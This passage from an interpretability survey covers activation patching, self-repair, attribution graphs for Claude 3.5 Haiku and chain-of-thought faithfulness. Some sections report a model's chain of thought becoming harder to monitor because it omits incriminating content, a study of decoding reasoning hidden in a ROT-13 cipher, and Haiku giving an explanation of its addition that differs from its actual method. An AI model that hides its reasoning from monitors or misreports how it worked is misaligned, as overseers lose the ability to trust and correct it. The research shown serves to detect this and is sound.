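When Liang and Pan corrupted the second input, copying in the clean residual stream at the first of these six positions restored about 80% of the correct answers. When they corrupted the third input instead, the same patch restored none, but patching the position where the model gives its answer restored 100% after the second layer. Together, these results suggest that the model uses the six vectors for the intermediate and sends the third input to the answer by a more direct route. A researcher who had corrupted only the third input might have concluded that the six vectors did nothing. Corrupting each part of the prompt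 separately controls for this error.

Another value was readable but apparently unused. Both a lens and a probe could detect the intermediate value at all six positions, but patching the later positions restored no correct answers.

### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can make an important part of a network look unimportant, because later layers may compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model. The test used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played.

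They compared two measures of a layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is how much its output adds to the answer's score when multiplied by the unembedding matrix, much as in the logit lens. Its total effect is how much the score falls when the layer is ablated and the later layers respond to the change. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it would be expected to be at least as large because ablation also removes information that later layers might need.

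To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated every layer's direct effect after each ablation. In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less once the attention layer that had promoted that answer was gone. These responses were strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 2 points to the answer's score would lower the score by only about 0.6.

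The control is to measure direct effects before and after an ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did, or to hold the later layers at their original values while removing the earlier one. The 2 points are more relevant to how the intact network reached its answer, while 0.6 is the relevant figure for how much the answer would change without the layer.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair comes from a process that is always running, not from later layers detecting damage and responding to it. In four models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the total effect on true-or-false answers. They also found what they call counterweights, later neurons and other directions that constantly oppose this signal. When an ablation weakens the signal, the counterweights oppose it less, which looks like repair.

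A single ablation can't distinguish between these explanations, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose. They found that a direction's contribution to the right answer roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Suppose the baseline is 1 and the slope is −3. The contribution is −2 in the normal model, where the dose is 1. It rises to 1 when the signal is neutral and to 4 when the signal is fully reversed. Intermediate doses show that this change is steady. Someone who compared only the normal model with one ablation would see a harmful neuron become helpful, and might conclude that it had started compensating for the ablation.

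The main neurons could affect 81 of the tested directions. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three doses predicted the results at two other doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. On a different task, seven of the ten attention heads examined in GPT-2 Small followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

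This is good evidence that some apparent self-repair is the release of an existing opposing force, but it is less clear how much self-repair this explains. Ahmad and colleagues mainly studied one task at one token and chose directions associated with words about truth and falsity, while McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers in a different model. An earlier study by Rushing and Nanda attributed self-repair partly to the rescaling that models apply to the residual stream and partly to a small number of neurons, and concluded that it probably has no single cause. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the cases they checked.

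### Directions that open a dormant route

Patching a single direction can produce exactly the expected change even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units, a, b and c, and simply outputs its input x:

a = x, b = 0, c = x

output = 2b + c

Unit c carries the input to the output. Unit a also holds the input, but the output does not depend on unit a. Unit b would change the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero. With an input of 2, the hidden vector (a, b, c) is (2, 0, 2), and with an input of 6, it is (6, 0, 6).

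Now suppose a researcher patches the direction made of equal parts a and b from the second run into the first. The second run's vector has a larger component along this direction because its a is larger. The patch adds the difference along the whole direction, which raises both a and b by 2. The result is (4, 2, 2), and the output is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, as if the input had been 6. The patch produces this output by using the information in a to activate b, which is otherwise dormant, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along this direction.

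Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had found that it does this partly by tracking which name came first. Makelov and colleagues searched for directions that would make the model score "John" above "Mary" when patched from a prompt with the names in the other order. The table shows how much of the right name's lead in score each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name scored higher on average.

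| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The warning sign is that one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect while the whole layer had almost none. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity can't affect anything later. Like unit a, these dimensions can contain information about the prompt without contributing to the answer.

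As a control, researchers can remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch again. For the MLP direction, this cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. A similar test on the residual-stream direction left most of its effect, at 127.5%. Researchers can also check how much the remaining part varies between ordinary prompts. If it hardly varies, it is probably dormant.

This could also explain the puzzling results about editing facts. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit Meng and colleagues made. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant route in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

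In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, including some that Makelov and colleagues themselves consider sound. They also argue that the illusions found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They still regard the examples as useful to the field.

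Makelov and colleagues concede part of this for the three-unit network. Rotating its hidden layer gives an equivalent network in which the supposedly illusory direction acts as unit c, so calling one direction real and the other an illusion is somewhat arbitrary. They argue that this doesn't apply to GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's activations with those of the residual stream. Whatever the term, the 13.5% result shows that most of the patch's effect depended on information that the MLP layer doesn't normally pass on.

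The "spider" swaps are less exposed to this problem. Gurnee and colleagues made them in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think such illusions are less likely, and used directions calculated in advance from unrelated text. The misleading direction in GPT-2 came from a search for one that would change the answer.

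## Connecting snapshots into a causal graph

Swapping "spider" for "ant" shows that a concept in the middle layers affects the answer, but not which earlier activations produced "spider" or which later parts of the network use it. Researchers need these links to turn separate findings into a reasoning path. They usually draw the path as a graph, where nodes are parts of the network or concepts it represents, and edges are arrows from causes to effects.

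### Patching one connection at a time

Researchers can find edges by refining activation patching. In ordinary patching, every later component of the network receives the changed activation. To test a single edge, the researcher gives the changed activation to one later component and the original to all the others.

Suppose attention head A outputs (2, 0) in the clean run and (0, 1) in the corrupted run, and a later head B normally reads a residual stream of (5, 3). For the test, B receives

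(5, 3) − (2, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 4)

while every other component still reads a stream that contains (2, 0). If the answer changes, the connection from A to B matters. The connections that matter for a task, together with the parts they join, form a circuit.

A well-known example is the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 Small has to choose between "Mary" and "John". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers identified the important heads for this task by manual analysis. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, which makes 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each patch takes a forward pass.

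According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), Conmy and colleagues later automated the search, and other researchers sped it up by using gradients to estimate the effect of each patch. But a researcher who finds an edge between two heads still has to work out whether it carries "Mary" or "the name that came first". The evaluation of a circuit can also depend heavily on how the researcher does the ablations.

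### Replacing the MLPs

Ameisen and colleagues draw edges between features instead of between heads or layers. The features of a sparse autoencoder don't suit this well, because they describe a snapshot and not the computation that leads to the next one. That computation still runs through the MLP's neurons, each of which may mix many features. A transcoder learns to do the MLP's job. It receives the MLP's input x and tries to produce the MLP's output y from a few active features:

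a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

ŷ = W_dec a

Here a is the list of feature activations, and JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Training uses the same kind of loss as for a sparse autoencoder, with y as the target.

Ameisen and colleagues mainly used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens the graphs, because networks often amplify the same concept across many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer.

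The researchers trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Claude model released in October 2024. The largest set for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Substituting transcoders for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Those prompts were harder than average, since the researchers excluded any on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.

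The substitute agrees with the original model only half the time, so it can't reliably show how the original reached a particular answer. The researchers therefore correct it separately for each prompt. They record the original's attention shares and rescaling factors on that prompt and hold the substitute's fixed at those values. At every layer and token position, they also add an error term equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's output. If the true output is (4, 1) and the transcoder produces (3.5, 1.2), the error term is (0.5, −0.2).

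The corrected version reproduces all the original network's activations and final scores on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms supply whatever the transcoders miss, no matter how much that is.

### One edge in numbers

After the freezing, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The input to each feature is therefore a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is an edge:

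edge = activation of the source × weight

The weight is the amount that one unit of the source adds to the target's input along all the fixed routes between them.

Take a "Texas" feature at the word "Dallas" with an activation of 3, and a "say Austin" feature at the last token of the prompt. (These numbers are invented.) For each unit of activation, the Texas feature writes (2, 1) to the stream. One attention head at the last token gives the "Dallas" position a share of 0.5 and otherwise copies the vector unchanged, so (1, 0.5) arrives. The "say Austin" feature reads the stream with weights of (0.4, 0.4). Then

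weight = 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

edge = 3 × 0.6 = 1.8

Suppose the feature also receives 1.5 from a "say a capital" feature, 0.7 directly from "Dallas" and 1.0 from error terms. Its total input is 5. If its threshold is 1, its activation is also 5, and the Texas feature supplies 36% of it. An edge is negative when one feature suppresses another.

These edges and nodes make up an attribution graph. It applies to only one prompt, because another prompt would have different activations and attention shares.

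### Pruning, grouping and testing

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning program estimates how much each node influences the output through all paths and keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of that influence. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges, which can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

People then label the remaining features and group them. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different forms and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so the researchers treated the three as one node. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

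The last step is to change a group of features in the original model and check whether the later groups and the answer respond as the graph predicts. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers usually set them to the negative of their normal value or lower. A transcoder feature is never negative on its own, so these tests can put the network into a state it would not normally reach.

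Part of the test is almost certain to succeed, because the frozen weights that the researchers used to draw an edge between two features also determine the direct effect of one on the other. The informative results are the effects further along the path, especially on the model's answer.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have learned from similar sentences to go straight from Dallas to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found both routes in the attribution graph. One route runs from Dallas features to Texas features, which combine with features for naming a capital to activate "say Austin" features. The other goes from Dallas to Austin without passing through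 Texas.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku itself, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other states' capitals. When they suppressed the features for the word "capital", the "say a capital" features weakened and the Texas features hardly changed. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model answer with something other than a capital. These results fit a graph in which the state and the request for a capital follow separate paths that join near the output.

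To test the intermediate step, the researchers drew a second graph for the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found its California features. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The shortcut from Dallas was still available but wasn't strong enough to keep the answer at "Austin", at least at the intervention strength they used. Similar swaps sometimes needed a stronger intervention when the new place was not a US state.

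Gurnee and colleagues' later "spider" swaps are similar evidence that a model uses an unstated concept. The graph also includes a claim about what activated the Texas features, and it showed a shortcut that a successful swap would not have revealed.

### 36 + 59

Haiku also correctly completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The graph contains several parallel routes. One estimates the sum, as features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another finds the last digit, as features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The routes meet late in the network, and 95 is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

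The last-digit route has an intermediate step because a feature only adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a single feature for "the sum is 5" responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals for these two sums add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs have the same numbers in the same positions. If the totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore first needs features for particular combinations, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features.

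The researchers could label the features unusually well because they ran the model on all 10,000 additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and saw exactly when each feature was active.

Suppressing the features for the final 6 weakened the whole last-digit route and left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, keeping the original tens digit but changing the last digit to 8. Adding 9 to itself would explain the 8, but the same reasoning predicts 92 when the features for the final 9 are suppressed, and the model answered 91. The exact wrong answers are therefore hard to explain, though the evidence for separate routes is good.

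When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. A graph for the question as worded in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the bare sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process. Because their graph is incomplete, we can't rule out that Haiku also carries a 1 somewhere. But its explanation leaves out the size estimate, which the interventions show it uses to reach its answer.

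This is not the only reasonable description of the computation. Around the same time, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how language models represent numbers and found evidence of clock-like calculations similar to those Nanda and colleagues had found in a small network. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features show high- and low-precision versions of that method. So two quite different lists of intermediates may describe much the same computation.

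The model uses its addition features in other settings too. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal began in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

The example closest to the sum in the first section is "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku completes with 27. In the graph, the features for "4 + 5" push the model toward the output "9". Together with features indicating that the expression has more steps, they also activate later features that use the 9 in the multiplication. The graph thus links an intermediate result to both what produced it and what used it. Lindsey and colleagues say this only suggests a general strategy for reusing such results.

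### Planning a rhyme

The couplet about the carrot and the rabbit also came from Lindsey and colleagues' work on Haiku. When they traced the word "rabbit" backward, they found an important group of features at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these influenced the choice of the last word. The researchers had expected the model to choose its rhyme only at the end of the second line.

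The researchers then suppressed both planned words and activated a feature for "green", one token at a time. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break, which locates the plan more precisely than finding "rabbit" in a readout would.

Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have lacked features for some planned words.

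### Computation missing from the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the researchers believe they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error terms are one cause of failure. They have arrows leading out but none leading in, so a researcher tracing an answer backward has to stop at one. In one test, a user hid a request for malware by scrambling its letters, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. Ameisen and colleagues could see refusal features later in the prompt but couldn't trace where those features came from.

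The graphs also include only active features, although inactive ones can matter too. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, a researcher needs to know why the declining features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin". To make such a comparison, a researcher must already suspect that the graph is missing something.

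A more basic problem is that the transcoders may reach the same outputs as the MLPs by a different mechanism. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating each other across several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not. If the original model works as the per-layer graph shows, the cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read but less faithful.

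To measure such differences, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the 18-layer model and to its corrected replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the mismatch grew considerably over the following layers. In another test, the researchers ablated features on 20 prompts and compared the effects on other features with the influence that the graphs assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs ranked every effect correctly. An attribution graph is therefore fairly reliable for identifying which features matter to one another, but unreliable for predicting the exact effects of a change many layers later.

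### Why attention went where it did

Because the graphs freeze attention, they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph correctly traced this to the earlier "Sally" but did not show how the model picked out that word from the others.

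Kamath and colleagues extended the method to cover this. The score a head gives to a pair of positions depends on the residual streams at both. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. A pair contributes

strength of feature i × strength of feature j × w

where w is fixed by the head's weights. With strengths of 2 and 3 and a w of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

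The researchers found that the model repeats "Sally" in two stages. Some attention heads match a first name with the title before it, which marks the first "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead.

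They had to make this change in about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough. They suspect that other heads had been compensating, as in the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues measured.

Haiku correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. The researchers had expected the method to show it recalling the colour of a banana and comparing that with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this. One set of heads attended strongly when the colour and the fruit matched, and another when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, apparently without the model first working out the total. Researchers who assume that a model must compute an answer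 to check it would therefore look for an intermediate step that may not exist.

On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to features marking the correct answer, but error terms prevented them from fully tracing how the model identified 1945 as correct. The method also explains each attention score individually, whereas the share of attention a token receives depends on how its score compares with all the others. To keep track of the heads, the researchers built these graphs from sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so edges that pass through an MLP are approximate.

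### The work of reading a graph

Outside researchers can now make attribution graphs for open models with the library from *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which also works through Neuronpedia. Training the transcoders takes more computing power than making the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides open software for training transcoders. Draye, Palit and colleagues used it on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100s, though the graphs they make still hold attention fixed.

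Human time is harder to reduce. The LessWrong forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* cites an estimate from a Neuronpedia podcast that an experienced person needs about two hours per prompt. Its author had spent several days annotating the Dallas graph by hand.

Features are also easy to mislabel. Even in the addition study, Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled the "6 plus 9" feature as "the sum ends in 5", because the text examples they had seen fitted both labels. The groups of features may not carry over to other prompts either. The researchers found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

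The LessWrong post proposes a workflow that automates part of the grouping. The workflow generates candidate concepts, measures how closely each feature aligns with them, and groups features by that alignment instead of by how similar they look. These groups should be easier to reproduce than ones made by eye, though researchers would still have to check by intervention that each group acts as a unit in the model.

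### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues define two scores that measure how much of a graph avoids the error terms. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from features or the prompt's tokens, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of all influence on the output that comes through paths starting at the prompt's tokens rather than at error terms.

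Suppose a path has three steps, and at each step 90% of the input comes from features or tokens and 10% from error terms. The completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is only

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

because an error at any step breaks the path.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported scores for four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base. The best design averaged 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement over 100 prompts. The replacement score means that about 38% of the influence on the output came from error terms, so nobody can trace it back to the prompt. The gap between the two scores is about what one would expect if small errors built up over five steps, since 0.902 to the fifth power is about 0.6.

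The winning design allows 360 active features per token, shared across all 36 layers, instead of a fixed ten in each. Training moved more of them to the middle layers, which are the hardest to imitate. Layer 16 averaged about 14 and the last layer fewer than one. A design with the same total but a fixed ten per layer scored 0.894 and 0.577, so sharing the total brought a modest improvement.

Draye and colleagues had earlier reported higher scores on GPT-2 and the small Llama model, about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because those models are much smaller and Zhuo and colleagues left out prompts whose next token was easy to predict.

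A graph can also score well but get the model's steps wrong. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder used more features in the first few layers than the difficulty of those layers would suggest. They connect this with an observation by Lange and colleagues that an early feature can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. A graph could then place a step earlier than the model performs it and still score well, because both scores measure how much influence passes through features, whether or not those features work as the original MLPs do.

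## Following reasoning across many generated tokens

An attribution graph explains why a model produced one token. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, generating each token in a separate forward pass. A graph for the answer might lead back to an earlier statement, such as "so the bracket comes to 21", without explaining why the model wrote it.

### What carries over between tokens

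A forward pass affects later ones through the token it adds to the text and through a cache. The cache stores the vectors from that pass that attention will need later, so the program doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

Cached activations can only carry information to higher layers. Suppose layer 30 of an 80-layer model adds the number 21 to the residual stream at some position. Attention at later positions can read the 21 from layer 31 onward. If layer 40 then computes 42 from it, only layers 41 to 80 can use the 42, even thousands of tokens later. A result can get back to the first layer only if the model writes it as a token. For this reason, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a transformer has to write out part of its reasoning when a task needs a long enough series of dependent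 steps. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token also carries at most 17 bits, while the residual stream holds thousands of numbers at each position.

The written chain of thought is part of the reasoning path, but it can omit or misstate what caused the answer. A model can complete several steps within one pass and write only the result. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it added 36 and 59, it left out the rough estimate of the sum that it had used. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because its chain of thought is less likely to include incriminating information.

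### Removing and rewriting steps

To study a long chain, researchers first split it into steps, for example at sentence ends, blank lines or markers such as "Step 3". They can then run the finished text back through the model, take a snapshot at each boundary, and compare the series of snapshots, called a trajectory, between solutions. They can also remove or rewrite a step and check whether the answer changes. This tests the chain's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches the computation behind the answer.

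In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) removed steps from the mathematical reasoning of five open models. They kept only problems that a model solved with written reasoning but got wrong at least four times out of five without it. They also deleted any step that gave away the answer by itself, and everything after the point where the model could already answer correctly.

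They then removed the remaining steps one at a time. After each removal, they had the model give five immediate answers. They left the step out if at least four answers were still right and the model might plausibly have written the shortened text. The models needed surprisingly little of their reasoning, with 18% to 31% of the steps remaining on average, depending on the model and the set of problems.

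The model may still have used the other steps when it first solved the problem. Suppose one step is "4 + 17 = 21" and the next is "doubling 21 gives 42". Removing the first makes no difference, because the model can read the 42 from the second. But it might never have written the second step without the first. Removal tests whether the model needs a step to reach the answer when all the later text stays in place, so it can miss steps that mattered because they led the model to write later ones.

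von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, avoided this problem by deleting the later text as well. They took 600 mathematics problems that nine open models had all solved and cut each model's chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each cut they made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, replacing the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia, or paraphrasing everything so far. The model then continued from the altered text eight times. With 35 altered versions of each chain, this came to 168,000 continuations per model.

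The models mostly recovered and reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and larger models recovered more often. Recovery often began with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check". Random characters or irrelevant text could more than triple the length of the chain. Because the model may have redone the altered step, an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the step didn't matter. McGrath and colleagues found similar self-repair within a forward pass, but here the repair appears in the text.

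Paraphrasing lowered accuracy even though it was meant to preserve the content. If the models had used only the meaning of their earlier steps, paraphrasing should have made no difference. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, and von Recum and colleagues think this made the models less likely to check their work. Paraphrasing also rewrote the whole chain up to the cut, while the other changes affected only one step, so comparing them isn't quite fair.

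### Trajectories of right and wrong solutions

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, took snapshots of activations from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B as the models solved school mathematics problems. The researchers prompted the models to begin each step with "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and took each snapshot at the token just before one of these markers, where the model has finished one step and is about to start the next.

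Linear probes predicted from these snapshots which step came next. For Step 1, accuracy was above 99% at every layer. For Step 5, it was between 58% and 77% at the first layer and passed 90% only after layer 6. When the model chose its own format, accuracy was still 83% to 93% at the best layers, compared with 59% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the model represents how far it has got, and does so similarly whether or not it numbers its steps. But this doesn't recover the model's reasoning path, because a snapshot can be recognizable as "before Step 5" without showing what the model worked out in Step 4.

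Comparing trajectories gave more information about the outcome. In the final layer, the average distance between the snapshots for Steps 1 and 2 was almost the same for right and wrong solutions (170.1 and 169.8). Between the last step and the answer, the average distance was 115.0 for right solutions and 101.6 for wrong ones. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from late snapshots whether the answer would be right. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, it scored 0.87 at the best layer and 0.83 on average, compared with about 0.63 for early snapshots.

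Most of this signal was already in the last snapshot. The classifier averaged 0.81 using only the activations just before the answer, so the movement between steps added just 0.02. The difference between early and late snapshots also doesn't show that activations reveal more than the text, since someone checking the arithmetic might find most of the mistakes in the later steps too. Still, accuracy improved modestly but consistently when the researchers steered the activations or otherwise intervened only in solutions the classifier predicted would fail.

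### What activations add to the text

Nikankin and colleagues compared activations with text in the removal experiment by choosing the order of removals in three ways. The first used gradients to estimate how strongly each step influenced later ones inside the model, the second had Gemini 2.5 Pro read the chain and rank the steps, and the third was random. The gradient method left the shortest chains in nine of ten comparisons, although its average advantage over random order was only about 2.5 percentage points. Gemini's ranking did worse than random order every time.

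They then trained probes to predict whether a step was important or removable, using the model's activations while it processed that step. Each probe was a small network that read the activations from every layer, averaged over the step's tokens. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini, reading the same chain, was right at most 60% of the time. Classifiers trained on the wording of the steps scored between Gemini and the probes.

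A step's activations can't depend on later text, so the probes were predicting the step's importance before the model had written the steps that would rely on it. When the researchers ran each step through the model without the problem or the earlier reasoning, the probes' accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points. The length of a step and its position in the chain explained little of the result.

The activations may still contain no information about a step's importance beyond what is in the text. Nikankin and colleagues ran one model's reasoning chain through a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. This probe predicted which steps were important to the first model about as well as a probe on the first model's own activations. The second model received only the text, so the information must have been available there. The activations held that information in a form that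 a small classifier could read, whereas Gemini, given no training examples, mostly failed to extract it.

The 80% figure also leaves out the hardest cases. The researchers labelled a step removable if they had used the influence estimates to rule it out at the start, and important if it remained at the end. They did not label the steps they removed in between.

### Reasoning written in a cipher

Activations could add much more to what the text shows if the text became unreadable. Training that rewards only correct answers might lead a model to reason in compressed or coded language. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) tests whether a lens can still follow such reasoning. It uses a 70-billion-parameter model trained to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so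 "spider" becomes "fcvqre". The model still gives its final answers in ordinary English.

The test used 50 two-step questions. One asked for the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. In its enciphered reasoning, the model named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time.

Fang and Marks then applied the logit lens to the activations at each token. In middle-to-late layers, the top word was often the English translation of the enciphered word the model was writing. The lens worked best around layer 58 of 80. They removed repeats from the list of top words and had a small language model turn the rest into readable English. A larger model compared these reconstructions with the true reasoning, which the researchers could recover by reversing the cipher. It rated the reconstructions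 well above unrelated transcripts, and highest when the list included only words the lens scored highly.

The test was easier than a real case might be. ROT-13 is simple enough to decode from the text alone. Fang and Marks also trained the model on translations of its original English reasoning, and made only limited changes to its weights, which may have left most of the English representations intact. They warn that if a code emerged through reinforcement learning, it might not correspond to English word by word, and the model might represent its reasoning in a less English-like form.

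### Models that reason in vectors

Some experimental models, such as Coconut and CODI, don't write out their reasoning. They feed the final-layer vector at one position back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. (CODI first passes the vector through a small extra network.) After a fixed number of these vectors, often six, the model writes its answer. Results can return to the first layer without becoming tokens, which removes the limit that otherwise forces a transformer to write out long computations.

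Whether such models compute step by step seems to depend on the problem. The small CODI model that Liang and Pan patched used its vectors to hold the intermediate result of a two-step calculation. With three steps, it formed both intermediate results in order. With four or more, the lens and the probes usually revealed only the last intermediate result, or sometimes the last two.

Liang and Pan trace this to a shortcut in the arithmetic. Because results wrap around at 50, multiplying by an input of 10 can only give 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so 50 possible earlier results shrink to five. The model can then get the right answer while keeping track of little that came before. When they made results wrap around at a prime number instead, multiplying by anything except zero kept different earlier results distinct. The model would then have had to follow the whole calculation, but its accuracy dropped,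 and the intermediate results became harder to find or disappeared.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on more familiar tasks. They stopped the vector reasoning early and made the models answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the answer almost never changed, even with no vectors. On the same puzzles, models that reasoned in text needed 47% to 98% of their steps to reach their final answers.

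Earlier researchers suggested that Coconut's vectors explore many possible solutions to these puzzles in parallel. To test whether the vectors help, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, after reasoning in text, or after a series of vectors, so that all three modes had the same training. Coconut's advantage over immediate answers disappeared. The original gains probably came from training on worked solutions. The model might still do some kind of search while it reads the prompt, but it doesn't need the vectors to solve the puzzles.

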